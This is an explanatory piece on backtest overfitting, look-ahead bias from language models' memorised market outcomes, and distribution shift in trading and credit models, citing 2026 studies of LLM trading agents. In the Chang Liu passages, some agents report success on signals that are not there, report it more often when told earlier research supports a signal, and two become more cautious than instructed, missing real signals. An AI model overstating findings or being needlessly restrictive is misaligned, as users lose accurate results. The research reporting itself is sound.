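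Held-back data can become a less reliable test even if the researcher never looks at them. Bailey and colleagues point out that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in those years and may unintentionally design the strategy to suit them.

The same happens when teams share a data set. If 100 teams follow the rule of testing only once, and each tests a worthless strategy on the same five years of data, the best annualized Sharpe ratio will average 1.13. Later teams will read about the winning strategy and start from its design. LeCompte, in *Insidiousness of Overfitting Investment Strategies via Iterative Backtests*, notes that researchers do not document the alternatives they considered, so nobody can know how many models have been tested on a given data set. This especially affects research on share returns, because many studies use the same price history.

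One remedy is to limit access to the test data. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes software in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them in three stages. The last stage's data can be opened only once, and the program writes a permanent record before opening them, so even a crash uses up the attempt. One proposed rule was to bet, on Mondays and Tuesdays, that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 would not fall far by the end of the day. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first stage, 3.34 in the second and 0.26 in the last, and the program rejected it.

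The second and third stages lasted about six months each, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of at least 1.4. The drop alone does not prove that the rule is worthless, but it does show that a Sharpe ratio above 3 can mean little when it comes from a short window and the rule was selected by a search.

### Searches run by language models

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes the search for trading signals as one of the most prominent uses of these systems in quantitative finance. A model writes a signal as code, runs a backtest and revises the code based on the result. It may run a hundred backtests before its user sees any results, so the user can no longer rely on their own sense of how many versions were tried.

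Software can count trials more reliably than people can remember them. Gencay's system runs every backtest through one program that logs it, and the hurdle a strategy must clear rises with the number of logged trials. Going from 100 to 10,000 trials raises the hurdle by about half if the spread of results stays the same. But the log covers only one search, so it omits earlier searches on the same data and the published strategies in the model's training text, which are themselves the best results of other people's searches.

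Repeating a search does not add much evidence either. Gencay ran a smaller version five times, with 18 trials each, and every run ended with the same type of strategy, which trades on bursts of volatility. All five strategies made money in the held-back years but failed the deflated test. Their Sharpe ratios were between 0.59 and 0.70, close to the 0.60 from holding the shares. Because the runs used the same data, they could all have picked up the same chance pattern. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 80 usable strategies, and the best went from a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 to −0.33.

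Zhang's software also rejects near-duplicates of earlier proposals, so 50 trials test 50 distinct ideas. But all the trials can still share a flaw. For example, of 232 daily rules for trading exchange-traded funds, four passed the first stage. Some of these bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise, so the signal carried no information. The rules made money because they owned the funds while prices were rising. Every rule that went on to the second stage failed it.

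Many users will skip these controls and simply ask an agent whether it has found something. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested how far to trust the answer. The agents received 700 months of simulated returns with eight possible predictors and had to say whether their model would beat the historical mean. In 110 samples no predictor worked, and in 80 others one predictor had a true R² of 1%. Some agents also received one extra sentence, which told them to report success only if they could reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, allowing for every model they had tried. For comparison, Chang Liu ran a conventional regression test that corrects for the number of predictors. The table shows how often each reported success:

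| | No signal | No signal, 5% rule | Weak signal | Weak signal, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

Without the extra sentence, the agents found more of the real signals than the regression test did, but they also reported many more that weren't there. When Chang Liu loosened the regression test to make as many false reports as each agent, none of the three agents had a clear advantage over it. A fourth agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, reported success about as often without a signal (40%) as with one (44%).

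### Are strict hurdles too harsh?

The two right-hand columns of the table support the common objection that strict hurdles reject good strategies along with bad ones. People who raise it usually propose requiring less evidence for strategies that have an economic reason to work, and judging related signals together, since many weak results that agree can be convincing when no single one is.

Good strategies do get rejected, as the 3% pass rate for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 also shows. But part of the loss in Chang Liu's experiment occurred because two agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, became more cautious than the instruction required. They detected 6% and 15% of the weak signals, respectively, while a regression test strict enough to give false reports in only 1% of no-signal samples would detect about 25%.

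In principle, economic reasoning makes a backtest more trustworthy if it raises the share of good ideas among those tested. Suppose a test passes 5% of worthless strategies and half of the good ones. If half of the ideas a researcher tests are good, 91% of those that pass will be good. That figure falls to 34% if one idea in 20 is good, and to 9% if one in 100 is. The deflated Sharpe ratio partly accounts for this, because a researcher who states one idea in advance has an N of 1 and faces almost no hurdle. In Gencay's data, holding the shares scores 0.99 when treated as a single idea stated in advance, and 0.45 when treated as one of the 102 trials.

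A backtest should get credit only for reasons that came before the result, and reasons have become easy to produce. In Zhang's software, the language model gives a rationale for every proposal, including the many that failed. Chang Liu tested the effect of telling agents that earlier research supports a signal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 61% of samples when one sentence told it this, and in 32% when the sentence instead said that prediction was very unlikely to work. For GPT-6.1 Terra the figures were 87% and 34%. The encouraging sentence also raised the rate of reported success in samples that contained no signal.

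Trading ideas chosen before any testing can also fail. Gencay specified a signal before seeing any results and tested it on 39 exchange-traded funds. The signal's Sharpe ratio was 0.34 in the design years and −0.15 over the nine years held back for testing.

Pooling works if the pool contains every signal that was tried, because luck then plays no part in choosing what goes into it. Pooling only the best signals can be more misleading than picking a single winner. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent worthless signals on five years of data and combines the best ten in equal parts. By luck alone, the ten will have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, and because their risks partly cancel out, the combination will show about 2.5. That is more than twice the expected Sharpe ratio of the single best signal.

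Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's defence of published share-return patterns falls between these cases. Their pool is far larger than a researcher's ten favourites, but it includes only patterns that researchers chose to study and journals chose to publish, so it leaves out the ideas that failed before publication.

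## How does knowledge of the future get into a historical test?

Look-ahead bias occurs when a historical test uses information that was not available at the simulated date. It often comes from how the data is prepared. Language models add another source, because their training text may describe the outcomes that a researcher later asks them to forecast. When Gencay deliberately included the next day's return in a strategy, the leak was obvious from the Sharpe ratio of 35. Most leaks improve results far less, so the test looks like an ordinary good backtest.

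### Leaks in ordinary data

Researchers usually scale a model's inputs by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If those two statistics come from the whole sample, the early rows contain information about the later ones. Suppose a share rises steadily from $50 in 2015 to $150 in 2025, averaging $100. The scaled 2015 price is negative, and a model can learn to buy whenever the scaled price is negative. In the historical test, this rule makes money on average even if prices move at random, because a price below an average that includes later prices has usually gone on to rise. Researchers can avoid this by computing both statistics on the training data alone and applying them unchanged to the later blocks.

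Economic statistics are often revised after their first release. An agency may report growth of 0.2% for a quarter and revise it to −0.3% a year later, and many databases keep only the latest figure. Delaying the series by its publication lag, as Le Grice did, gives each figure the right release date, but the figure can still be the revised one. Only an archive of the figures as first published solves this. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes the same problem in restated company accounts and corrected news stories. It also describes a newer case, in which a trading agent writes a summary into its own memory after a trade and then reads it at an earlier simulated date.

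Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that are still around. A backtest on today's members of the S&P 500 leaves out firms that failed and includes others years before they grew large enough to join. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from older research that the distortion is 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points of return a year. A short list of well-known companies can distort returns much more. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used 56 of today's largest American companies. Equal holdings of the 56 shares returned 40.1% over 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Equal weighting may account for part of the gap, but any strategy that traded this list in 2020 started with a large advantage.

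Hindsight in the choice of companies can be harder to see than a list of famous names. FinCon, a trading system built from several language-model agents, included a company in its portfolio only if more than 800 news articles covered it across the training and test periods together. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test. Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that reconstructed past index membership or dealt with companies that dropped out.

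Researchers can easily match news to the wrong day's price. The closing price of an American share is normally set at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish earnings after that. If a researcher joins headlines to prices by calendar date, a headline from 16:05 is matched with the 16:00 close, and the simulated trader buys on the news at a price set before it was published.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on data from January to November 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and shorts it after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date and trades ran from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. When headlines were replayed by publication time and trades started at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458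 trades. The apparent profit came entirely from the 178 headlines published after the close. In the calendar-date test, trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points on average, which implies that the other trades lost about 15 on average.

| Wang's test | By calendar date, from that day's close | By publication time, from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rule, per trade | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
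| Headlines after the close only | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |
| Next-day move after bad earnings news, in the direction of the news | +0.79% | +0.08% |
| Correlation of a word-list tone score with the next day's return | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Correlation of a language model's tone score with the next day's return | 0.050 | 0.021 |

The two columns differ both in when the news becomes visible and in the price the trader pays. Another of Wang's experiments separates these two effects. Language-model agents saw the evening's headlines before deciding, but their orders still filled at the next morning's open. Their returns were no better than those of agents who saw only the news published before the close. For shares with evening news, the decisions made with early headlines earned nothing over the next five days measured from the open, and 0.53% measured from the previous close,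 though the 0.53% could be chance. Early news therefore adds little to returns in a backtest unless the simulator also lets the trader buy at the price from before the news.

### When the training text contains the outcome

Even when every input is correctly dated, knowledge of the future can get into a historical test through the model's training data. A language model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. A model with a cutoff in 2025 was probably trained on what journalists and analysts wrote about 2020, including which shares went up and why. Time series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of past data series, can have the same problem if those collections cover the test dates.

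On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the open model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A backtest that gives this model the loan headline and counts a favourable reading as a forecast may be measuring only the model's memory of the price rise.

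Gao and colleagues measured whether a language model answers from memory by adding the probabilities it assigned to "up" and "down" as the next word. A sum near one means that the model is very likely to answer from memory, and a sum near zero means that it is very likely to abstain. The average sum was clearly positive in the years up to the model's cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero in 2024.

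They then checked whether the model's reading of headlines worked better on the dates it seemed to remember. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in the reading went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That figure rose by 0.067 points, or about a third, where the recall measure was one standard deviation higher. In 2024 this extra effect disappeared. The recall answer also predicted next-day returns before the cutoff without any headline. In a second task, forecasting companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the extra effect was about 12%.

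*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about how markets behaved from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on questions about share prices, where an answer within 1% got full credit, to 93% on how prices reacted to particular events.

The same researchers created a leak on purpose. They further trained two small open models on data for 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was within the training period. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training period, accuracy fell by about a fifth for both. A researcher who saw only the gains would have concluded that the extra training had worked.

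### Wang's replay of three markets

Wang's benchmark is designed to close the ordinary leaks and then measure what the model has memorized. It covers 2020, when the market crashed and rebounded; 2022, when it fell; and January to November 2026, when it rose. An agent manages $100,000, can hold at most ten of the 56 stocks, and cannot sell short. After the close of every fifth trading day, it receives market indicators, its own positions, and price data and recent headlines for each stock. It returns a list of orders, which fill at the next open with trading costs.

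A headline counts only if it came out before the close. If its timestamp is doubtful, it is given a later time. For example, an item with a date but no time is treated as published at the end of that day.

The software runs each period in two versions. In named runs, the agent sees everything. In blind runs, codes replace the company names and tickers, day numbers replace the dates, and every price series starts at 100. The software also masks well-known executives and products in the headlines and rescales price targets so that they reveal nothing about the real price.

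Wang's software checks for leaks by replaying the model's recorded replies on a copy of the market in which random numbers and headlines replace everything after a chosen cut day. Whatever the agent saw up to that day must match the original exactly. If it differs, something from after the cut had reached the prompt. The check needs no new calls to the model, so running it on every result takes little computation.

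Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all. One was the calendar-date join, and another added the next day's return to the prompt. The third read headline times as four hours earlier than they were, and the fourth dated some headlines three days before they came out. At first the cuts fell 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, and the check missed 12 leaks, all of them one-day leaks in the 2026 runs. It missed them because the agent decides only every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a decision day. Once Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48. The check covers only what reaches the prompt, so it cannot detect knowledge inside the model.

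Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta completed 91 runs. They ranged from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones and did not include the strongest models of 2026. Wang split each run's return into factor exposure (to the market, company size, growth and momentum) and alpha. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, although four or five of 91 worthless strategies would be expected to pass a 5% test by luck. In the median run, factor exposure accounted for 78% of the return.

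One run is a weak test because it lasts about a year and its alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Only a skill worth about 14% a year or more would have been distinguishable from luck. The average alpha over all runs, a more precise estimate, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from a run with no skill. Removing the headlines, or giving each share another company's headlines, made no measurable difference to returns.

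The memory results are harder to interpret. Wang gave the models no data and asked them how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Guesses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not reliably different from zero. The 2022 correlations were 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama model. So GPT-5.6 Luna held a good deal of information about 2022, but adding real names to its data did not improve its forecasts. Across all the models, named runs returned 1.3 points more than blind ones, mainly because the agents held more shares when they could see the names.

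Wang concludes that the models remember the period but do not use the memory in this task. The run-by-run figures make that conclusion less certain. GPT-5.6 Luna's average alpha was 6.7 points higher with names than without in 2020 and 2.8 points higher in 2022, both well before its cutoff. In 2026, most of which came after its cutoff, alpha was about 3 points lower with names. Memory would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because there were six runs of each kind per period. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also follows the pattern in 2022 but not in 2020.

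### How much of the profit is memory?

Li, Kim and colleagues removed survivorship bias from their tests, but not the language models' memory of the past. They rebuilt two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, and first tested them on the four famous shares and the six months for which earlier work had reported success. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio on Tesla had been 2.68. In the rerun, it was 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

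The agents were then tested on data from 2004 to 2024, using shares drawn from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the market. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. On shares with strong recent returns, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's best alpha, 6.6% a year on the shares with strong recent returns, had a p-value of 0.35.

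GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of those twenty years. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result, because memory could only have helped the agents, and the agents still lost to simple strategies. That is a good argument against the agents, but it doesn't help estimate how much memory adds to the returns in a backtest that looks profitable.

*Profit Mirage* tries to measure this by comparing periods. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five agents, all built on GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The market rose by about 13% in each period. In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

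The drop is large, but this design cannot show that memory caused it. Half a year is too short to estimate a Sharpe ratio reliably, and the five agents' results are not independent because the agents share a model and a market. Two periods with similar index returns can also differ in which shares rose and how smoothly. Xu and colleagues point out that a fall in performance after the cutoff is not enough to identify memorization, because the market has also changed.

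Li, Zeng and colleagues offer a second test that holds the period fixed. When they altered the agents' inputs for ten large companies by removing news, replacing prices with random ones or changing the indicators, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Memory of what happened in that period would explain this, but so would a fixed opinion, such as that Nvidia is a good company, which doesn't require knowledge of any particular date.

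Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, come closest to isolating the effect of memory, because they keep the test data fixed and change only the model's training data. They trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on web pages collected no later than that year. They then taught each model to follow instructions using examples built only from its own year's documents, since ordinary instruction data could have reintroduced later knowledge. To check the cutoffs, they measured how well the models predicted the wording of news headlines, quarter by quarter, and found that errors began to rise at each model's cutoff.

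The trading test used about 61,000 headlines from 2014 to 2024. The models classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. In the dated version, each headline went to the model whose training text ended the year before the headline. In the other version, the 2024 model classified every headline, including those about events covered in its training text. The researchers ran the same comparison on PIT-4B, a larger dated series from another team. The effect in the table is the change in next-day return for a one-standard-deviation change in the model's signal.

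| Model | Effect, dated (basis points) | Effect, future seen (basis points) | Sharpe ratio, dated | Sharpe ratio, future seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

For the better forecasters, knowledge of the future raised the Sharpe ratio by 4% to 14%. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the difference between the two models' answers, not the gain from using the model that had seen the future. That gain was 4.7 basis points, from 28.3 to 33.0.

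Much of the predictive power therefore remained when a model's training data ended before the outcome. But a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 may not be attainable, because the portfolio trades daily and the study does not mention trading costs. The study also gives no rule for headlines published after the market closed. If those count towards the same day, part of the dated models' success could come from the calendar-date leak, which a training cutoff cannot remove.

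*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team that trained dated models also found the bias modest in next-day forecasts from news. These estimates may be too low for the models that traders would use. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, and models that small retain fewer details than one the size of Llama-3.3-70B, which recalled Kodak's rise from a date alone. Gao and colleagues' tests suggest that the size of the bias also depends on the task, since it was a third for headlines and 12% for investment spending.

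### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the training cutoff, and live trading arenas go further by testing only on days that have not yet happened. Both approaches leave a short sample. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 needs about four years of data before its measured ratio is expected to be two standard errors above zero, and few people will still be using the same model by then. In Wang's benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff in June 2026, which leaves less than half a year of clean data. The test also covers only the market conditions that followed the cutoff, and outsiders cannot easily verify the cutoff date that the vendor states.

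Training a model only on text from before a fixed date leaves a long clean history to test it on, but the researcher has to build the model. Each round of DatedGPT's pretraining took about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time, for a model far weaker than commercial ones. Merchant and Levy (2025) argue in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that at a larger scale, a shortage of old text is also an obstacle, in addition to money. The biggest models learn from trillions of words, many of them collected recently, so there may not be enough old text to train a strong model that stops in, say, 2010.

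Masking names and dates works with any model and takes little effort, but it can leave cues in place. A headline about a pandemic vaccine, for example, identifies its year even without a date. Masking also removes information that a forecaster with no knowledge of the future would use, and Roy and colleagues cite research in which this loss did more harm than the bias that masking was meant to remove. Wang found that agents held more shares when they saw real names, so a gap between named and masked returns can come from greater risk-taking rather than memory.

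Recall prompts, such as Gao and colleagues' question about a name and a date, measure a model's knowledge of the future but do not remove it. They take little compute and no retraining, though Gao and colleagues' version requires access to the model's probabilities. Neither good nor poor recall shows whether that knowledge affected the model's historical results. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well but did not clearly trade better for it. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that fails the recall question may still have the knowledge and use it when given a different prompt.

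The newest approach corrects the model while it is answering. Before each word, a language model gives every candidate word a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, compute the scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with a prompt designed to bring out whatever the model remembers about that company and date. They then subtract part of the second set:

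corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

In this formula, α is the strength of the correction and is unrelated to investment alpha. Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when given the data, which makes "buy" 73% likely if those are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α = 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, so the two options are equally likely.

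The correction is stronger when the model is unusually confident about a date compared with other dates for the same company, and it drops to zero when the model is no more confident than usual. This is meant to remove only the model's memory of particular outcomes and keep its general opinion of the company.

Li, Wang and Ma tested the method on five open models and five very large companies. For the most affected model, the correction cut average backtest returns for 2010 to 2020 by 67%. In 2025, after the models' cutoffs, it changed the Sharpe ratios of the three larger models by no more than 0.10. The 2025 figures matter more than the lower past returns, which could also result from damaging the model. They also ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio on the old data and again in 2025, and the correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. The method needs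 access to the model's scores and one extra pass through the model for every word it writes.

Merchant and Levy's version uses two small helper models. One learns from text that the large model should forget, such as everything after 2010, and the other from text that it should keep. The method adjusts the large model's scores using the difference between the helpers' scores. The helpers can be as simple as counts of three-word sequences, so the correction adds almost no computation. In tests on Google's Gemma models, it reduced recall of past company takeovers with little loss of general ability. Merchant and Levy did not test it on trading returns. The difference between the helpers' scores is mostly noise if a helper is built for a different text layout from the one the large model is writing.

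### Why detection is unreliable

Roy and colleagues built a system to discard only the forecasts that came from memory, without changing the model. It relies on membership inference, a family of methods that use a model's own probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. They applied five such methods to seven open models, 50 large American companies and 42,800 prompts covering January 2019 to June 2024.

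The researchers tested methods for identifying which models had a given date in their training data. With 0.5 being a coin toss and 1 being perfect, the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54 after the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale. Before that adjustment, the methods scored as high as 0.99, mostly because different models produce scores on different scales, which made the models easy to tell apart.

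Another part of the system scored a perfect 1.0, but that score is uninformative. The researchers had defined "in the training data" by the model's cutoff, and this part used the distance between the forecast date and that same cutoff.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and a 49% improvement from filtering, but the second version withdraws both results. The original backtest deducted trading costs from the returns of the comparison strategies but not from those of the new method. The test dates were about 21 days apart, but the calculation annualized the returns as if they were daily, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. The filter also removed nothing on 57% of the company-dates.

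With these errors corrected, no filter beat the plain average of the models' forecasts, and dropping the weakest model did better than any filter. Even that comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers estimated that a study like theirs would need about 862 informative trading days to detect a difference of the size they observed, and they had 277.

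## What happens when the market changes after the test?

A forecaster can pass a test that has no leaks and no repeated trials and still fail in use, because the market differs from the one it was trained on. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Some shifts have causes outside the market, such as the 2020 pandemic. Funds that use forecasters cause others, when many of them trade on the same patterns and then have to sell at the same time.

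### Changed inputs and changed relations

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it forecasts. The data follow a joint distribution with two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first part, p(x), is how often each combination of inputs occurs. The second, p(y|x), is how likely each outcome is for given inputs. Either can change without the other.

Suppose 80% of a lender's past borrowers had low debts and defaulted 2% of the time, while the other 20% had high debts and defaulted 10% of the time. The model learned both rates correctly.

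| | Share with high debts | Default rates (low, high debts) | Actual defaults | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 20% | 2%, 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Change in p(x) | 50% | 2%, 10% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Change in p(y\|x) | 20% | 4%, 20% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

When the mix of borrowers shifts toward those with high debts, defaults rise and the forecast rises with them, provided the past data included enough such borrowers to learn their default rate. When the relation between debt and default changes, the applications look the same, so the forecast does not change even if defaults double. The lender can spot the first change on the day the applications arrive, but can spot the second only from outcomes, and a one-year default rate takes a year to observe.

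A test period that directly follows the training period rarely contains a change in the relation the forecaster learned. If such changes occur at random, once every five years on average, a one-year test has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and five years of live use have a 63% chance. Even when a change falls within the test year, the average score includes the months before it and so understates the drop in accuracy.

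When the market changes during a model's test, the model scores badly and its designer drops or reworks it. The models that reach live use are therefore mostly those tested in a calm year, much as banks tend to launch strategies after strong markets. Walk-forward testing over twenty years gives a fairer estimate of accuracy because it covers several such changes.

### How much old data to keep

After a break, the older data describe a market that no longer exists, but the newer data may be too few to learn from. Take an asset whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Its average daily return fell by 0.04 percentage points, or 10 points a year, 250 trading days ago. A forecaster predicts the next day's return with the average over a window of n days since the break and m days before it. The expected squared error of that average, measured against the asset's new average return,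 is

σ²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² × δ²

where σ is the daily standard deviation and δ the fall in the average. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is bias, which grows with the share of old days. With 250 new days, the errors are as follows, with squared errors in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Old days added | Noise | Bias | Total squared error | Typical miss (points a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
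| 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.063 |
| 250 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.049 |
| 750 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.044 |
| 2,250 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.041 |

Adding 750 stale days cuts the squared error from 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. More generally, old days lower the error whenever

δ < σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two periods' average returns, here 0.073 points. So old data help when the change is too small to detect reliably. A test for this break at the 5% level would find it less than one time in ten. The 750 old days would keep helping until about 15 years after the break.

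With 750 old days, the forecast is still too high by 0.03 points a day on average, or 7.5 points a year. For a single asset, this bias does less harm than the noise in a forecast made from recent data alone. But if the same break hit 100 assets whose returns are otherwise unrelated, and a fund held all of them in equal amounts, the noise in the 100 forecasts would mostly cancel out while the bias would remain. The forecast for the whole portfolio would miss by about 0.006 points a day using only recent data, and by 0.03 with the old data included. A researcher who compares windows by their average squared error per asset, as is usual, would pick the one that is worse for the portfolio.

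The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann analyzed this trade-off for regression forecasts in 2007. In practice nobody knows the date or size of a break, and estimating them adds error. Forecasters often compromise by averaging the forecasts from windows of several lengths.

### Detecting regimes, or tuning across them

A regime is a stretch of time in which the statistical relations in a market stay roughly stable. Some funds try to detect the current regime and switch models to match. They often use a hidden Markov model, which represents the market as moving between a few unobserved states, each with its own average return and volatility. They update the probability of each state after every new return.

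Detecting a market change from returns works far better for volatility than for average returns. Suppose an analyst starts out undecided between two states with normally distributed returns and wants to be 95% sure which one holds. If daily volatility has doubled from 1% to 2%, that takes about four trading days on average. If volatility has stayed at 1% and the average daily return has fallen by 0.04 percentage points, it takes about 3,700 trading days, or 15 years. A fund can use a detector to decide when to cut its risk, but it will rarely learn in time that a small edge has gone.

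Detecting regime changes can also introduce look-ahead bias. Standard software can estimate the probability that the market was in a given regime on each past day, using either returns up to that day or returns from the whole sample. The whole-sample estimates separate the regimes more clearly. A backtest that uses them to switch models will switch near the start of each crash, based on later returns that no trader had at the time.

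Le Grice adds two objections. A detector that picks the wrong state also picks the wrong model, and tuning a model for each state risks fitting it to past regimes that may never return. Le Grice's alternative is to look for settings that work in several kinds of market at once, so that nobody has to identify the current one. For each of five models, Le Grice tried 30 settings and backtested each on 2022, 2023 and 2024, training only on earlier years. Each setting received one score:

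score = 0.4 × (average return ÷ 15%) + 0.4 × (average Sharpe ratio ÷ 1.5) − 0.2 × (average drawdown ÷ 10%) − penalties

The penalties apply to any setting that lost money in any of the three years, and they practically rule out a setting that lost more than 20% in a year. The table shows the Sharpe ratios for four of the models, a combination of two of them, and the American share index.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (held back) |
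|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.90 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | −0.56 | −1.26 | −0.75 | −0.63 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| XGBoost and TabNet combined | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 2.44 |

The combination did much better in 2025 than in any of the tuning years, when its Sharpe ratio averaged 0.54. That is odd, since tuning picks settings that suit the tuning years, but one year is too short to rule out luck. The tuning method alone doesn't explain the jump either, because all five models were tuned the same way and their 2025 Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.63 to 1.37. The FT-Transformer had the best result of 2022 and almost nothing in the next three years, which is the failure the method should prevent.

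The three tuning years may also be more alike than they look. Le Grice counts them as separate regimes because the distributions of daily returns and volatility differed significantly between every pair of years. That comparison doesn't show whether the relation between inputs and returns changed. The S&P 500 rose by about 25% in both 2023 and 2024.

Le Grice's other evidence is that the combined model's picks beat chance in every quarter of 2025. Over the year, 24% of the shares it bought finished the next day in the top tenth, and 25% of those it shorted finished in the bottom tenth, against 10% for random picks. But volatile shares finish in both the top and bottom tenths more often than stable ones, so a model that had learned only which shares are volatile could beat 10% in any market regime without predicting which way they would move.

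### Banks' models in the pandemic

The pandemic changed both the inputs to default models and the relation between those inputs and defaults at once. Unemployment and output moved further in a few weeks than they had in most models' training data. The relation to defaults changed because governments supported incomes and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. British lenders agreed not to record these payment holidays as missed payments, so a borrower in trouble could have the same credit file as one who was paying on time.

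In August 2020, the Bank of England asked UK banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. About 35% reported that the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. The Bank attributed this to large movements in economic variables, which forced banks to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones. About half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to them.

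The 35% is based on banks' own reports and does not measure how far accuracy fell. It may also be too low for credit models. Many borrowers were on payment holidays, so banks could not yet see in August which of them would default, and a model could already have been wrong without anyone being able to tell. The Bank's 2022 and 2024 surveys, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, covered adoption, uses and risks, but not how long the damaged models took to recover.

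The problem comes back when a bank refits its models. In data from 2020 and 2021, borrowers whose income collapsed often didn't default, because of pandemic support. If the bank includes those years, the model may underestimate how much income matters. If it excludes them, the model loses its only recent example of a severe shock.

### August 2007

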